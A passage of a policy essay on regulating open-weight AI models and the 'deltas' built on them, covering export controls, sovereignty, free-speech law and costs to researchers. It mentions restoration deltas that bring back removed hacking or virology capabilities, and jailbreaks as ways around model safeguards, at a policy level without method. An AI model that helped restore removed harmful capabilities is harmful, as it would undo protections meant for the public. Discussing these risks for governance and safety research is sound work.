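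*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Deltas complicate the first two questions. If a law banned publishing new models but not existing ones, a developer could release an upgrade as a delta for a model that people already have. Moonshot could have distributed Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, since it builds on the public Kimi K3. LMSYS and the Stanford group used the same method to stay within Meta's licence. A ban would therefore have to cover deltas, with an exception for the very large number of harmless ones.

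The shutdown in June illustrates the concern about sovereignty. Customers worldwide lost Fable within hours, whereas a government that had downloaded an open model would still have had it. A government that ran an American core with an American hazard module could keep using the files it had, but it might need a US licence for every update to the module.

American law would also have limited influence over Chinese developers. In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to be both open source and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS, an American think tank, describes them as a possible shift in policy, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers the implications for other countries' AI sovereignty. Moonshot still published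 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If Moonshot has kept the version with more hacking knowledge, Chinese controls could require it to protect that version and any delta made from it, which an American rule could not easily do.

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no law or rule that bans open weights or requires a licence to publish them.

### After the first upload

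Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. For a delta, the best chokepoint is usually its owner, before anyone uploads the file. After that, the remaining options for control depend on the base model.

A single upload practically ends control of a delta if its base model is public and small enough to run on an ordinary computer, as with the adapters that Civitai banned. Controlling a secret base model also protects against every delta made for it.

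Kimi K3.1 Pro is a very large public model, so a person might download an adapter for it in seconds but need to rent a cluster of processors to run the combined model. The NTIA similarly says that whole models are easier to reach through legal measures if they need commercial data centres. A government could require cloud companies to check customers who run certain models, although this would do little about a foreign state with its own data centres. The need for so much hardware would also offer less protection as hardware improved or people made smaller versions of the model.

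Some of these chokepoints can stop harmful use without requiring officials to identify the delta. A cloud company, for example, can investigate a customer who is using a model to break into computers, whether the customer downloaded a delta, trained one or found a jailbreak.

### Whether a file of numbers is speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of licensing because it lets officials stop speech in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

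*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights lack general protection because they work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be speech because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a chatbot's answers are hard to treat as communication between people because they often express views that nobody at the company holds, but that laws about weights might still raise constitutional questions in some cases.

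Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for most deltas, because someone who downloads a restoration delta normally wants to run the restored model, and no person reads the numbers. Researchers are a partial exception. Zhong and Raghunathan were able to identify erased topics from a delta, so a scientist who publishes one with a paper on unlearning gives colleagues evidence they can examine. The same file could serve both purposes, so a court might have to consider why someone published it and for whom.

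If courts treated weights as speech, the design of the rule would matter a great deal. A compute threshold applies whatever the model has learned, but a rule that singled out deltas containing virology would depend on their subject, and courts usually uphold content-based restrictions on speech only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The government could reply that it was regulating what the file enables a computer to do, not any idea it expresses. It would clearly have a compelling interest in preventing biological attacks, but it would struggle to justify restricting a delta that people could easily replace. A subject-based rule therefore suits deltas best but is also the most exposed to a constitutional challenge, and evidence of marginal risk would be part of its defence.

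In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there, and the court must also rule promptly. Lutnick's letter offered no comparable protections. For deltas, a deadline after which the developer could publish would be especially valuable, because most people who make them cannot wait long or pay for a lawyer.

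Even if weights are not protected as speech, a paper that explains how to train a delta is much closer to ordinary speech. A licensing system might keep the delta off the internet while the training method stayed public. This would still help if the method required scarce data, but not in a case like Alpaca's, where the data was public too.

### Costs for researchers and small developers

Large companies would cope with licensing most easily. Anthropic's technical staff met officials three days after the June letter, and the company had its models back in less than three weeks. A student with a single adapter would probably not publish it.

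Reviewing every delta would be impractical. An official who spent one hour on each of the 63,288 image adapters that Africa and colleagues found on one platform would need about 35 years at 1,800 hours a year. Most small developers depend on other people's base models. Just Security pointed out in August 2026 that most universities, start-ups and public-interest organisations will never have the money to train a leading model from scratch, so they adapt open ones to local languages and laws. A rule that made them prove every adaptation harmless would take away much of the benefit of open base models.

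Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, but would do little about misuse inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, a professor might also need a licence before showing an unpublished delta to a foreign student in the same laboratory.

Safety research would suffer too, because researchers need restoration deltas to test new defences. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with a risk assessment determining how open a model should be. For deltas, this could mean publishing nearly all of them freely and sharing the few that add a serious capability only with vetted groups. A developer's claim that its model is safe would be less credible if independent researchers needed permission from the developer's government to test it.
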